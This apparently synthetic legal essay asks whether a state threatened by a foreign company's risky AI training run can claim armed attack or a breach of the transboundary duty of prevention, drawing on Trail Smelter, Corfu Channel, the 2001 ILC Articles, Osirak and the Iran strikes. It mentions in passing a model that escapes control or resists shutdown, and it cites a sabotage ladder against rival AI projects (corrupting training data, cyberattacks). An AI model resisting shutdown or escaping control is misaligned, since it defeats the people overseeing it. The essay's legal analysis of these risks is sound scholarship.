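# Treating dangerous AI training as a hazardous cross-border activity rather than an armed attack

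## The no-harm principle and the two claims a threatened state could make

International law has long dealt with dangers that begin in one country and do damage in another, such as factory smoke, river pollution and reactor accidents. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, which involves a long computation called a training run, may belong among them. A capable enough model could cause mass harm abroad if the developer lost control of it, or if someone misused or stole it. Suppose a government learns that a company in another country is about to train such a model. It has no authority to inspect the data centre or order the company to stop. The host state does have that authority, so the threatened government's legal adviser has to decide what to accuse the host state of.

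The threatened state could claim that it faces an armed attack, arguing that the project, or the host state's part in it, amounts to a grave use of force against it or is about to become one. This claim is attractive because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself by force against an armed attack. The threatened state could then lawfully strike the data centre if the claim held, but if the claim failed after the strike, it would itself have used force unlawfully.

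The threatened state could instead accuse the host state of failing to prevent serious harm from crossing its border. This claim rests on the no-harm principle, under which a state may not use its territory, or knowingly let others use it, to cause serious injury to other states. Lawyers call the forward-looking side of that principle the duty of prevention. The claim can be made even if the company obeys every law of the host state and the host government wishes its neighbours well, because the complaint is that the government has power over a dangerous activity and is not taking proper care. It supports demands for information, a study of the risks, safeguards or a pause, and later perhaps a lawsuit or non-forcible pressure, but it does not permit a strike.

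### An invented case

The following hypothetical case will test both claims. State A has 10 million people and no large AI laboratory. A private company in State B will start a three-month training run in four months. In its own document, the company estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. State B has not told State A about any of this.

If the company's figure is right, the expected death toll in A alone is 100,000 (1% of 10 million), though the run will most likely end without a disaster. A must therefore complain about a risk, before any injury occurs, and it has at most seven months before the run ends.

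### Three founding cases

The oldest of the three decisions concerned ownership of an island, not cross-border harm. Palmas, or Miangas, is an isolated island about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the nearest islands of what was then the Dutch East Indies. The United States claimed it as part of the territory Spain ceded in 1898, but learned after an American general landed there in 1906 that the Netherlands also claimed it. The two governments gave the dispute to a single arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, who found for the Netherlands in *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), an award of the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

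To decide who was sovereign, Huber had to explain what territorial sovereignty is. He described it as the exclusive right to act as a state in a given place, and added that this right carries a duty, "the obligation to protect within the territory the rights of other States". This reasoning fits A's position well, because A cannot send inspectors into B while B's authority there is exclusive, so if B does not protect A from what happens on B's territory, nobody can. But Huber made the remark in passing and did not decide how much protection a state owes.

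A Canadian company smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, and sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it caused damage. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to deal with the rest. In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a portal on environmental law. The tribunal then spent three growing seasons studying the fumes, using recorders on the ground and balloons and aircraft above the valley.

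In its final decision, the *Trail smelter case* (1941) in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, the tribunal found no new damage since October 1937 but put the smelter under lasting controls because damage might recur. It held that no state may use its territory, or let it be used, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

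Lawyers cite this award very often, but it is a weaker precedent than that suggests. Canada had already accepted responsibility in the convention and did not dispute the general principle. The tribunal knew of no earlier international ruling on air or water pollution, so it relied on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. Some of those decisions went against the complaining state. Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting a shared river system partly because Missouri did the same thing itself. A state accused of dangerous training could not raise this objection against State A, which has no large laboratory, but could raise it against a threatened state that was training comparable models at home.

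The award also came after years of actual damage, whereas A has only a forecast. The case closest to A's problem in the tribunal's reasoning is a Swiss dispute over a shooting range. The canton of Soleure sued neighbouring Argovia because the range endangered its territory, and the Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting without waiting for a casualty. After Argovia planned improvements, the court let the shooting resume and told Soleure that demanding an end to all danger went too far. By that reasoning, A could expect B to reduce the risk but not to eliminate it. A would answer that the risk people should tolerate from stray bullets is a poor guide to the risk they should tolerate from something that could kill everyone.

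The Corfu Channel case added the element of knowledge. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain counted 44 dead in its pleadings; the International Court of Justice's summary of the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) gives 45. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines or connived with Yugoslavia in laying them. The Court found neither claim proved, and the minelayers remain unknown.

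Albania still lost, by eleven votes to five, because the judges concluded that it must have known about the mines. Albania kept a close watch on the strait. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. When the Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, observers saw and heard it clearly. On the day of the explosions, the lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first mine went off, but nobody warned the ships. The Court held Albania responsible for this failure, relying in part on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

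The word "knowingly" matters a great deal for A. The Court refused to presume that a state knows of everything that happens on its territory, and the invented facts do not say whether B's government has read the company's document. A could fix this by sending it a copy. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a similar approach to hostile cyber operations. In 2021 a UN group of government experts treated a state as knowing of an operation if it was aware of it or if someone had notified it in good faith. That norm is voluntary, but a government that had received the warning would struggle to claim ignorance under any rule.

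The Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty when its navy swept the channel for mines three weeks after the explosions, against Albania's express wishes. It treated Albania's own failures only as an extenuating circumstance. So even a state that has been wronged does not gain a right to enter the other state's territory and deal with the danger itself.

### What binds the host state, and to what

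None of these decisions binds B, since awards and judgments bind only the parties to them. A needs a rule that binds states generally, and without a treaty on dangerous training it has to rely on customary law, the unwritten law that arises when states follow a practice and accept it as legally required. There is good evidence that the duty of prevention is customary law. Governments endorsed the duty in the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and the Rio Declaration of 1992, and the International Court of Justice confirmed it in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. But both declarations concern damage to the environment, so B can question whether the custom covers AI.

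The duty requires a state to exercise due diligence in preventing harm, but not to succeed. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) describes due diligence as reasonable efforts by a state to inform itself of foreseeable problems and to take appropriate measures in good time. A careful state may therefore escape blame for an accident. A needs to establish the harder proposition that a careless state can be in breach before anything has gone wrong.

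A state can be careless even when it takes as much care as it usually does. The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 arose from Britain's failure to stop the building of Confederate warships in its ports during the American Civil War. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. If B's government replies that it has no power to intervene because it has no statute on AI training, A can cite the *Alabama* tribunal against it.

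Lawyers still disagree about the legal character of due diligence. According to UNIDIR, some treat it as a general principle, some as an obligation in its own right, and others as a standard for measuring compliance with another duty. The Commission took up the subject as a separate project in 2025, and its Special Rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged the lack of clarity in her first report, which appeared in April 2026. A would do best to rely on the third view and plead due diligence only as the standard for the duty of prevention, so that its case does not depend on how the debate ends.

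The developer here is a private company, and international law does not ordinarily treat a company's acts as those of the state where it operates unless the state directs or controls them. The state is responsible for its own failure to act. The Trail Smelter tribunal was less clear about this when it called Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", but it went on to describe Canada's duty as one of ensuring that the smelter operated properly. The distinction is clearer in the Corfu Channel case, where the Court held Albania responsible without knowing who laid the mines. The Court later reasoned in the same way in the Tehran hostages case, holding Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy from attackers who were not part of the state, because Iran knew of the danger and could have acted.

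A should therefore accuse B's government of failing to examine the project, impose safeguards or tell A about it. A does not need to prove that B ordered or wanted the training run.

### The 2001 Articles

The Corfu Channel formula leaves a gap for activities that are dangerous but lawful. Laying mines in a shipping channel plainly violated other states' rights, but training an AI model does not in itself violate anyone's rights, and no general rule of international law forbids it. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts for codifying and developing international law, adopted nineteen articles on such activities in 2001.

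The Commission had been working since the 1950s on state responsibility, which covers the consequences of wrongful acts. It saw that this framework did not fit cases in which a state did nothing wrong but serious harm still crossed a border. Its examples were space flight and nuclear power. In 1978 it made such harm a separate topic. Pemmaraju (2023), the last of the three Special Rapporteurs who led the work, recounts this history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*.

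That history could weaken A's case. The first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that a state's failure to take preventive steps should not by itself give other states any right of action. His successor, Julio Barboza, would have allowed a claim only once the failure had caused harm. Either rule would be useless to a state whose complaint concerns a catastrophe that might leave no survivors. In its final commentary, the International Law Commission moved away from both proposals and accepted that failure to carry out the duty of prevention could engage a state's responsibility. B's lawyers can still use the earlier proposals to argue that the point was never settled.

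Because the Articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit, A can demand precautions without first proving that the training is illegal, and it can still argue illegality later. In exchange for this coverage, the Commission gave affected states a right to take part in managing the risk but no veto over the project, so the Articles do not entitle A to insist on cancellation.

The Articles are also not a treaty. The Commission drafted them in the form of a framework convention, but the UN General Assembly only took note of them, as Pemmaraju recounts. The International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty that grew out of them. A can cite the Articles as evidence of customary law, but B can reply that any given article was a proposal that states never accepted.

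### Why the Articles do not depend on the word "ultra-hazardous"

Discussions of catastrophic technology often use the term "ultra-hazardous activity", which comes from tort law, the domestic law of compensation for injuries. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), English judges made a mill owner pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been negligent himself. The American Law Institute built on that idea in its first *Restatement of Torts*, which in 1938 applied the word "ultrahazardous" to uncommon activities whose serious risks even the utmost care cannot eliminate. The label made the operator strictly liable, meaning liable without fault.

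Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer at the International Labour Organization, brought the term into international law in his 1966 lectures at the Hague Academy. He used it to mean that an accident, even an improbable one, could have consequences so far-reaching that ordinary liability rules would leave victims without justice.

The International Law Commission kept Jenks's idea but did not base the Articles on his term, "ultra-hazardous". Its commentary describes an ultra-hazardous activity as one whose danger is "rarely expected to materialize" but could be grave if it did. The Articles apply to a risk of significant harm, which the Commission measures by probability and magnitude together. They therefore cover a low probability of disaster and also a high probability of lesser but still significant harm, which a rule for ultra-hazardous activities alone would have missed.

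The Commission also considered listing the covered activities. A working group of the International Law Commission reported that some governments and members thought a general definition gave states too little guidance on what they had to do. But a list would leave things out and would quickly become outdated as technology changed. A list written in 2001 would almost certainly have omitted AI training. The Commission also reasoned that, outside a few specially regulated fields such as nuclear power, the danger depends mostly on how and where someone carries out an activity.

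State A's adviser can therefore leave the word "ultra-hazardous" out of the claim. A 1% chance of killing everyone is a low probability of disaster as the Commission uses the term, if the figure is credible and training meets the Articles' other tests of scope.

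## What a claim of armed attack would have to prove

State A's adviser should test the armed-attack claim first, because only that claim could justify a strike. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and the exception in Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". To rely on that exception, A would have to show that the training run is a grave use of force, that State B is responsible for it, and that it is under way or imminent. A would also have to show that only force could stop the run and that the planned strike would go no further than needed to stop it.

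### A grave use of force

The usual test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It said it was defending El Salvador against an attack by Nicaragua, which it accused of arming rebels there. The Court held that "scale and effects" separate an armed attack from lesser uses of force, and that giving rebels weapons is not an armed attack. The United States rejects the distinction and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack, as Roscini notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (2026).

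The scale and effects test measures how grave a use of force is, so A would first have to show a use of force. A may point out that no attack in history has had the scale of a catastrophe that kills everyone, but that doesn't make the training run a use of force. The run is a computation inside a building in B, and nobody is aiming a weapon at A.

The law on cyber operations is the closest guide to where force begins. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) explains that force requires a weapon of some kind and that lawyers judge force by its effects. Physical harm clearly counts. A growing number of states also count serious damage to computer systems, and a few, such as Norway, would include widespread economic damage. On Buchan's reading of state practice, however, a state that plants attack software in another state's networks has not yet used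 force, although it may have made an unlawful threat. A has a weaker claim than a state with hostile software already in its networks, because the model is unfinished and has not left B's data centre.

The claim would look stronger if the model later escaped and, say, shut down A's hospitals. Most writers on the subject think a state breaks Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force against the other state, which would rule out accidents. Buchan disagrees. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China demanded that NATO take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", and Buchan reads this as a sign that fault does not matter. Katie Johnston makes a similar argument about armed attacks in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), which also includes Buchan's and Roscini's articles. She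 argues that the definition of an armed attack requires neither fault nor intention, and that the use of AI does not raise or lower the threshold.

These arguments would help A after a disaster, but they concern AI systems that a state deploys, and they still require harmful effects. Buchan also requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, and that the causal connection is close enough to justify holding the state responsible. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union ask whether the state could reasonably have expected the effects. A would point to the company's 1% estimate as proof that someone foresaw the catastrophe. B would answer that a reasonable state does not expect an outcome with a 1% chance of happening.

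In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether China's development of AI could trigger an American right of self-defence. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that this development would qualify as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, even though China is a strategic rival of the United States and has a national plan to lead the world in AI. A has a much weaker case, because it concerns a private company's training run in a friendly country.

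### Attribution to State B

Even if A could prove this first element, it would still have to show that the run was B's own act, and the *Nicaragua* judgment shows how hard that is. The Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had no proof that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which the contras committed those abuses. B's government has given the company no comparable support and has only let the project go ahead.

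If B's defence ministry carried out the training, the conduct would automatically be attributed to B, even if officials had exceeded their orders. Some lawyers also think that a private group can commit an armed attack without any state behind it, in which case A would not need to attribute the training to B. But in either case, the computation would still not be an attack. A might instead argue that B's failure to restrain the company justifies force, but that argument relies on a separate and contested doctrine.

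### Imminence

Because the run has not started and may never hurt anyone, A would need a right to act before an attack. The classic formula for that right comes from a dispute over an 1837 raid, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels, and set it on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote to Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

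Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows anticipatory self-defence at all. If it does, Roscini argues, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. He finds no basis in Article 51 or in the general practice of states for using force against an attack that is merely possible. A falls far short of this standard. It has four months before the run begins and seven before it ends, and by the company's figures the catastrophe is far from unavoidable. Even after training ended, harm would follow only if someone lost control of the model, misused it or stole it.

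Some modern versions of imminence give less weight to time. O'Meara, in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, calls the question unsettled and describes scholarship and state practice that treat imminence as a matter of several indicators. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published one such list in 2012, part of which the journal JUSTICE quotes. It asks about:

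- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the harm
- whether there will be later chances to act that would cause less damage

A does very well on scale and perhaps well on the last question. It does poorly on immediacy and probability, and the run is not part of any armed activity. A sympathetic lawyer could let extreme scale outweigh the rest, but the list only helps to decide whether an armed attack is imminent and does not turn another kind of danger into an armed attack.

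### The argument from the last chance to act

A's best argument is that the danger could be harder to stop once training ends. During training, it depends on a large, visible facility that A can locate and the company can switch off. Afterwards, the company may hold a file that thieves can copy, or a model that resists attempts to shut it down. If the harm is also irreversible, a state that waits for the attack to begin has in practice given up its right of self-defence. The law already makes some allowance for extreme cases. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to say that using them would always be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

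If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII* makes this argument most directly. It is a proposed treaty article from the website for a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. States could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities as a last resort. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

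The parties to such a treaty would accept these actions in advance, which A and B have not done. The draft would also allow action against states that never joined, but a treaty cannot take away those states' protection under the Charter. If Article 51 already covered AI projects as clearly as the drafters suggest, states would have less need for the new authorisation.

The argument from the last chance to act is also weak because many states could use it. Any government that sees a rival growing stronger can say that it must act now or never. Kutty (2025), in *Israel, Qatar, and the Limits of Self-Defense*, gives the example of Russia, which presented its 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly as anticipatory self-defence against NATO's expansion. A could answer that a documented risk of human extinction is a much narrower ground than fear of a rival. That is a good argument for changing the law,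 but the existing rule requires an attack.

### Necessity and proportionality

Force is necessary only if measures short of it would not protect the state. According to Roscini, A does not have to try alternatives that it can reasonably expect to fail. But A has not yet raised the matter with B, whose government can order the company to stop and has shown no ill will. A can also go to the Security Council. On the present facts, the claim also fails on necessity.

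A's case on this element is nevertheless the most likely to strengthen over time. If B refused every request and the Council did nothing, A would have a serious argument just before the training run that only force remained. A record of reasonable offers would support both that argument and the claim about prevention.

Proportionality is the easiest element for A to prove, at least on the view that Roscini and most scholars hold. They compare the force used with the force needed to stop the attack, so a single strike that ended the run could be proportionate. An older reading compares the response with the attack itself. The International Court of Justice leaned towards this reading in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, when it found that the United States had acted disproportionately by destroying two Iranian frigates and other craft after a mine damaged one American warship and killed nobody.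 On that reading, A would have no attack to compare with the destruction of the data centre.

### A proposal to relax imminence

*Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (Grimal and Pollard, 2022) proposes a change to jus ad bellum, the law on when states may resort to force, that seems at first to suit A. The change would let a state use force against a grave threat that is not imminent if an advanced AI system had worked out that acting sooner would do less harm.

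A state that acts in 2021 against an attack expected in 2029 can hardly say that force is its last resort, because it has eight years left to try other things. The proposal addresses this problem by having an AI system forecast events up to 2029 and apply the necessity test to the situation at that date. If the forecast showed that every peaceful course led to the attack, the state could act in 2021. The proposal compares the system to a chess engine that calculates the middle game and endgame before choosing an opening. It would also require the system to weigh the aftermath of the war.

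Even if states adopted this proposal, it would probably not cover the training run. Grimal and Pollard discuss AI as an adviser or decision-maker, whereas A fears AI as the source of the danger. They also still require the threat of a grave use of force, which is the first requirement A's claim fails to meet. Finally, their proposal depends on a forecast good enough to rule out the alternatives, and A has only the company's estimate, under which disaster is unlikely.

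Roscini doubts that such a system could do this at all, because necessity and proportionality depend so heavily on context that programmers would struggle to code them. Grimal and Pollard call their own conclusion controversial and accept that current law does not generally permit pre-emptive force.

### A prediction that states will act anyway

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will attack and disable any rival's AI project that seems likely to give that rival dominance or to escape its control, whether or not the law allows it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's success or loss of control would threaten other states' survival, and that data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to defend.

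"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, which the paper says will probably be unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. A can also use the paper's comparison with the first atomic test. Before that test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The company's figure is more than 3,000 times higher.

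A cannot cite any of this as a legal justification. A forecast that states will sabotage each other's projects, like a forecast that they will spy on each other, does not settle whether they have a right to. In principle, enough sabotage could change customary law, but only if states openly claimed such a right and others accepted it. Covert saboteurs usually admit nothing. Corn and Jensen point out that no state has asserted that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, although many lawyers think it was. The prediction is also mainly about AI superpowers that can threaten each other's projects, whereas A has no large laboratory and might not be able to carry out such sabotage.

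### Osirak

The closest precedent for striking a facility before it becomes dangerous is Israel's raid on Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Iraq had not yet started the reactor. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq meant to use it to make atomic bombs, that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel, and that years of diplomacy had failed. It added that the reactor would soon be running and that bombing it then could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was arguing that this was its last chance to act, and A would make the same argument about the end of training.

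The Council did not accept it. In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June, it condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. It also noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors had found its safeguards satisfactory.

States reached this result for different reasons. Britain's representative said that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity, which echoes the *Caroline* formula. The United States voted for the resolution on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The vote therefore did not settle whether a state may ever act before an attack, and A could argue that the United States would have taken a different position if Israel had done more to pursue diplomacy first.

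But Israel's case was stronger than A's in most respects. A hostile government owned the reactor, and Israel feared that this government would build a weapon and deliberately use it. A's one advantage is that the company has put the risk in writing, whereas Iraq denied having any military purpose.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

More recent practice is less uniform. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel told the Security Council that Iran had enriched uranium beyond any civilian need, obstructed inspectors and developed warhead plans, according to a scholars' petition on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law site. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency acknowledged on 17 June that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

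Commentators disagree about what Israel then claimed in writing. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) treats the Israeli and American letters to the UN as claims of anticipatory and collective self-defence. An essay on the legal site Just Security notes that Israel's letter of 17 June did not expressly invoke self-defence.

The first reactions split along political lines. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the Israeli operation, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to another essay on Just Security. The same essay cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who concluded within hours that the operation was almost certainly illegal. Federica D'Alessandra, a co-chair of the International Bar Association's Rule of Law Forum, said in the IBA's *Airstrikes on Iran* that a state using force must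 show that the threat is imminent. A state that used force to stop dangerous AI training would have to show the same.

The split between lawyers and governments widened after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* reports that international lawyers broadly agreed the operation was illegal, while many states reacted mildly or even supportively. It discusses whether governments are returning to the idea that force can be "illegal but legitimate", or to an older right of self-preservation.

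A government that declines to criticise an ally's strike has not necessarily accepted a legal right to bomb suspicious facilities, and anyone who calls a strike "illegal but legitimate" concedes that it was illegal. Tolerance also depends on who strikes whom. Kutty recounts that when Israel bombed a Hamas office in Qatar in September 2025, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, with American support. Qatar was a mediator on good terms with Washington. B has no quarrel with A, so it resembles Qatar more than Iran.

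The 2025 strikes also raise a practical doubt about necessity. Opinio Juris reports that the strikes cut off inspectors' access, so the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer account for about 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A strike on the data centre could likewise leave A worse informed. The company would keep its staff and methods, and perhaps a partly trained model stored elsewhere. B would have little reason to tell A what happened next.

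On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain suffered damage soon afterwards. Iran was by then at war with the United States and Israel, and its state television said the strikes concerned the centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Iran did not claim that training AI there was an attack on it, so the strikes are no precedent for A.

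Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* examines the attacks under the law of armed conflict, which binds attacker and defender alike, and sets aside whether Iran had a right to use force. Under that law, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Having trained an AI model there in the past is not enough, even if armed forces now use the model. Roscini adds that the ban on attacking civilian objects applies even when destroying one is essential to self-defence. So even with a valid claim under Article 51, A could not lawfully bomb the company's data centre unless B's armed forces were using it or planned to.

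## Whether training an AI model counts as a hazardous activity

State A's other claim, that State B is failing to prevent serious harm, does not require an attack. It does require an activity of the kind that the duty of prevention covers, and the 2001 Articles define such activities in detail. Under Articles 1 and 2, an activity qualifies if:

- international law does not prohibit it
- someone is planning it or carrying it out in the host state's territory, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control
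- it involves a risk of significant harm in another state
- the harm would come about through the activity's physical consequences

Training an AI model easily passes the first two tests, and it passes the third if the company's figure is credible. The fourth is much harder to pass because a training run produces a file of numbers.

### A lawful activity in the host state

A easily meets the first test because training is lawful. Training would remain lawful even if A proved its case, because a state's neglect of its duty of prevention does not make the activity itself illegal, as the International Law Commission explains in its commentary.

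The second test covers planned activities, so A need not wait four months for the run to begin. The Commission also treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so B cannot deny jurisdiction because foreigners own the company or the data centre. The two states need not share a border either, which matters for a danger that could spread over the internet.

The answer would be less clear if the company had its head office in B but rented computers in a third state, C. When jurisdictions compete, the Commission gives priority to the state with territorial jurisdiction, which would be C. But it also expects states with concurrent jurisdiction to comply individually and, where appropriate, together. A would do well to write to both governments, since C can switch off the computers and B can give orders to the company.

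### Probability and size

The third test is where the company's 1% estimate comes in. The International Law Commission took its idea of a "combined effect" of probability and magnitude from a 1990 European code of conduct on accidental pollution of shared rivers and lakes, but it did not lay down a formula. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which for A's 10 million people gives these results:

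| Chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Expected deaths in State A |
| --- | --- |
| 1% (the company's estimate) | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 in a million (Compton's limit for the first atomic test) | 30 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

"Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and objectively measurable detrimental effect on something like health, property or agriculture. A factory that was certain to kill 1,000 people in a neighbouring country would far exceed this threshold. If the size of a harm can make up for its low probability in the way the table assumes, the training run still qualifies when the probability is 0.01%.

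The risk also depends on the number of runs. If companies in B carried out 100 runs, each with an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%. Article 2 does not define "activity", so A could argue that the activity is a whole training programme, while B would prefer to count each run separately.

### When a risk becomes too speculative

If the only test were probability multiplied by harm, almost any activity could count as hazardous, because any scenario that ends in human extinction produces a large number unless its probability is minute. The International Law Commission did not want states to owe duties over "virtually any activity", and it excluded activities with a "very low probability of causing significant transboundary harm".

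B would say that 0.01% is a very low probability, so the exclusion settles the matter. A could reasonably reply that the exclusion seems to be aimed at unlikely harm of a moderate kind, because it comes straight after a sentence about harm that is significant but not disastrous. For disasters, the Commission asked only for a low probability. But it gave no number for "low" or "very low", so a court could draw the line above 0.01%.

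The quality of the evidence probably matters more than the size of the estimated probability. The Commission judges risk by what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known. A risk therefore counts even if the company underestimates it or is unaware of it, but harm that no informed observer could have foreseen does not count as a risk, even if it later happens. A 0.01% estimate based on tests of the model and a plausible account of how people would die could therefore count, while a 1% estimate with no evidence behind it might not.

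The company's figure falls between the two. It comes from the people who know the project best, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But such an estimate is usually an expert judgement, whereas the physicists could at least use calculations to assess the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A will have to prove that the figure is credible. If the probability were a few in a million, A would be relying almost entirely on the size of the disaster and should expect a court to call the risk speculative.

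A training run can also become hazardous after it has started. The Commission gives the examples of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake and a structure in which scientists later discover a weakness, and the Articles apply from that point on. Similarly, the Articles could start to apply to a training run that looked harmless at first if tests partway through showed that the model had learned to break into computer networks.

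### What "physical consequences" leaves out

The International Law Commission limited the Articles to physical consequences to keep the subject manageable. Without that limit, a state might have complained about economic damage from a neighbour's interest rates. The Oxford report *Cyber due diligence in international law* (2022) traces the limit to 1983, when Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, found too little state practice on non-physical consequences and no broad agreement on what made competition between countries unfair.

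That explanation alone would give A little to worry about, since the harm at issue is mass death, not the effects of an economic policy. But the Commission also required the activity itself to have a physical quality, and the harm to flow from that quality. Its example was a stockpile of weapons. The Articles cover the danger of an accidental explosion, because explosives can blow up by their nature. They do not cover the danger that someone will use the weapons in war, because storing them does not entail that use.

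B's lawyers would rely heavily on this. The physical qualities of a training run are its heat, its noise and its use of electricity and water, none of which will kill anyone in A. The model's danger comes from information, which B would say the Commission left out.

A can reply that both the activity and the harm are physical. Quentin-Baxter said that the topic would include "all physical uses of territory giving rise to adverse physical transboundary effects". A building full of computer chips is a physical use of territory, and deaths are a physical effect. The danger travels between them as signals, but a signal that shuts down a generator is as much a physical cause as a spark. A court might accept this argument, or it might find it too clever, because by the same reasoning a telephone call has physical consequences.

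Lawyers have argued for years about a similar problem with cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual is an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to these operations. According to *Transboundary harm* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, the experts behind the manual agreed that a cyber operation can cause transboundary harm without damaging objects or injuring people. Beatrice Walton's *Duties Owed* takes a similar view and applies the law on transboundary harm to low-intensity cyber attacks.

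*Cyber due diligence in international law* supports this position with older practice. States have brought claims over lost revenue, the cost of relocating people and even anxiety about possible nuclear damage. Radio conventions of 1927 and 1932 required their parties not to let their stations interfere with other countries' communications. This evidence is useful but not overwhelming, because a state can bring a claim that the law does not support, and the radio rules bound only the countries that joined the conventions.

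A has less to prove than a state complaining about stolen data. A fears deaths, which are physical harm under any definition, so it only has to show that the duty of prevention can cover a danger that travels as information. Anyone who applies that duty to cyber operations already accepts this, because cyber operations always travel as information. Whether the duty binds states as customary law in the cyber context is a separate question.

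The same difficulty comes up in domestic law. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts should make those who host and use advanced models strictly liable for the harm they cause. He admits that the case is no "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally applied the ultrahazardous label to activities that threaten injury and property damage, not financial loss or data theft. He thinks the doctrine could expand, especially where a cyber risk becomes a physical one.

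The stockpile example also suggests how to sort the routes by which a model could do harm. For each route, A should ask whether someone would have to make a new decision before anyone was hurt. It should also ask whether the danger arises in training or only on release, since a danger that begins on release may justify only conditions on release. The company's 1% risk could combine several routes. If loss of control made up only a tenth of it, that route alone would still carry a 0.1% risk, or 10,000 expected deaths in A.

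### A model that acts on its own

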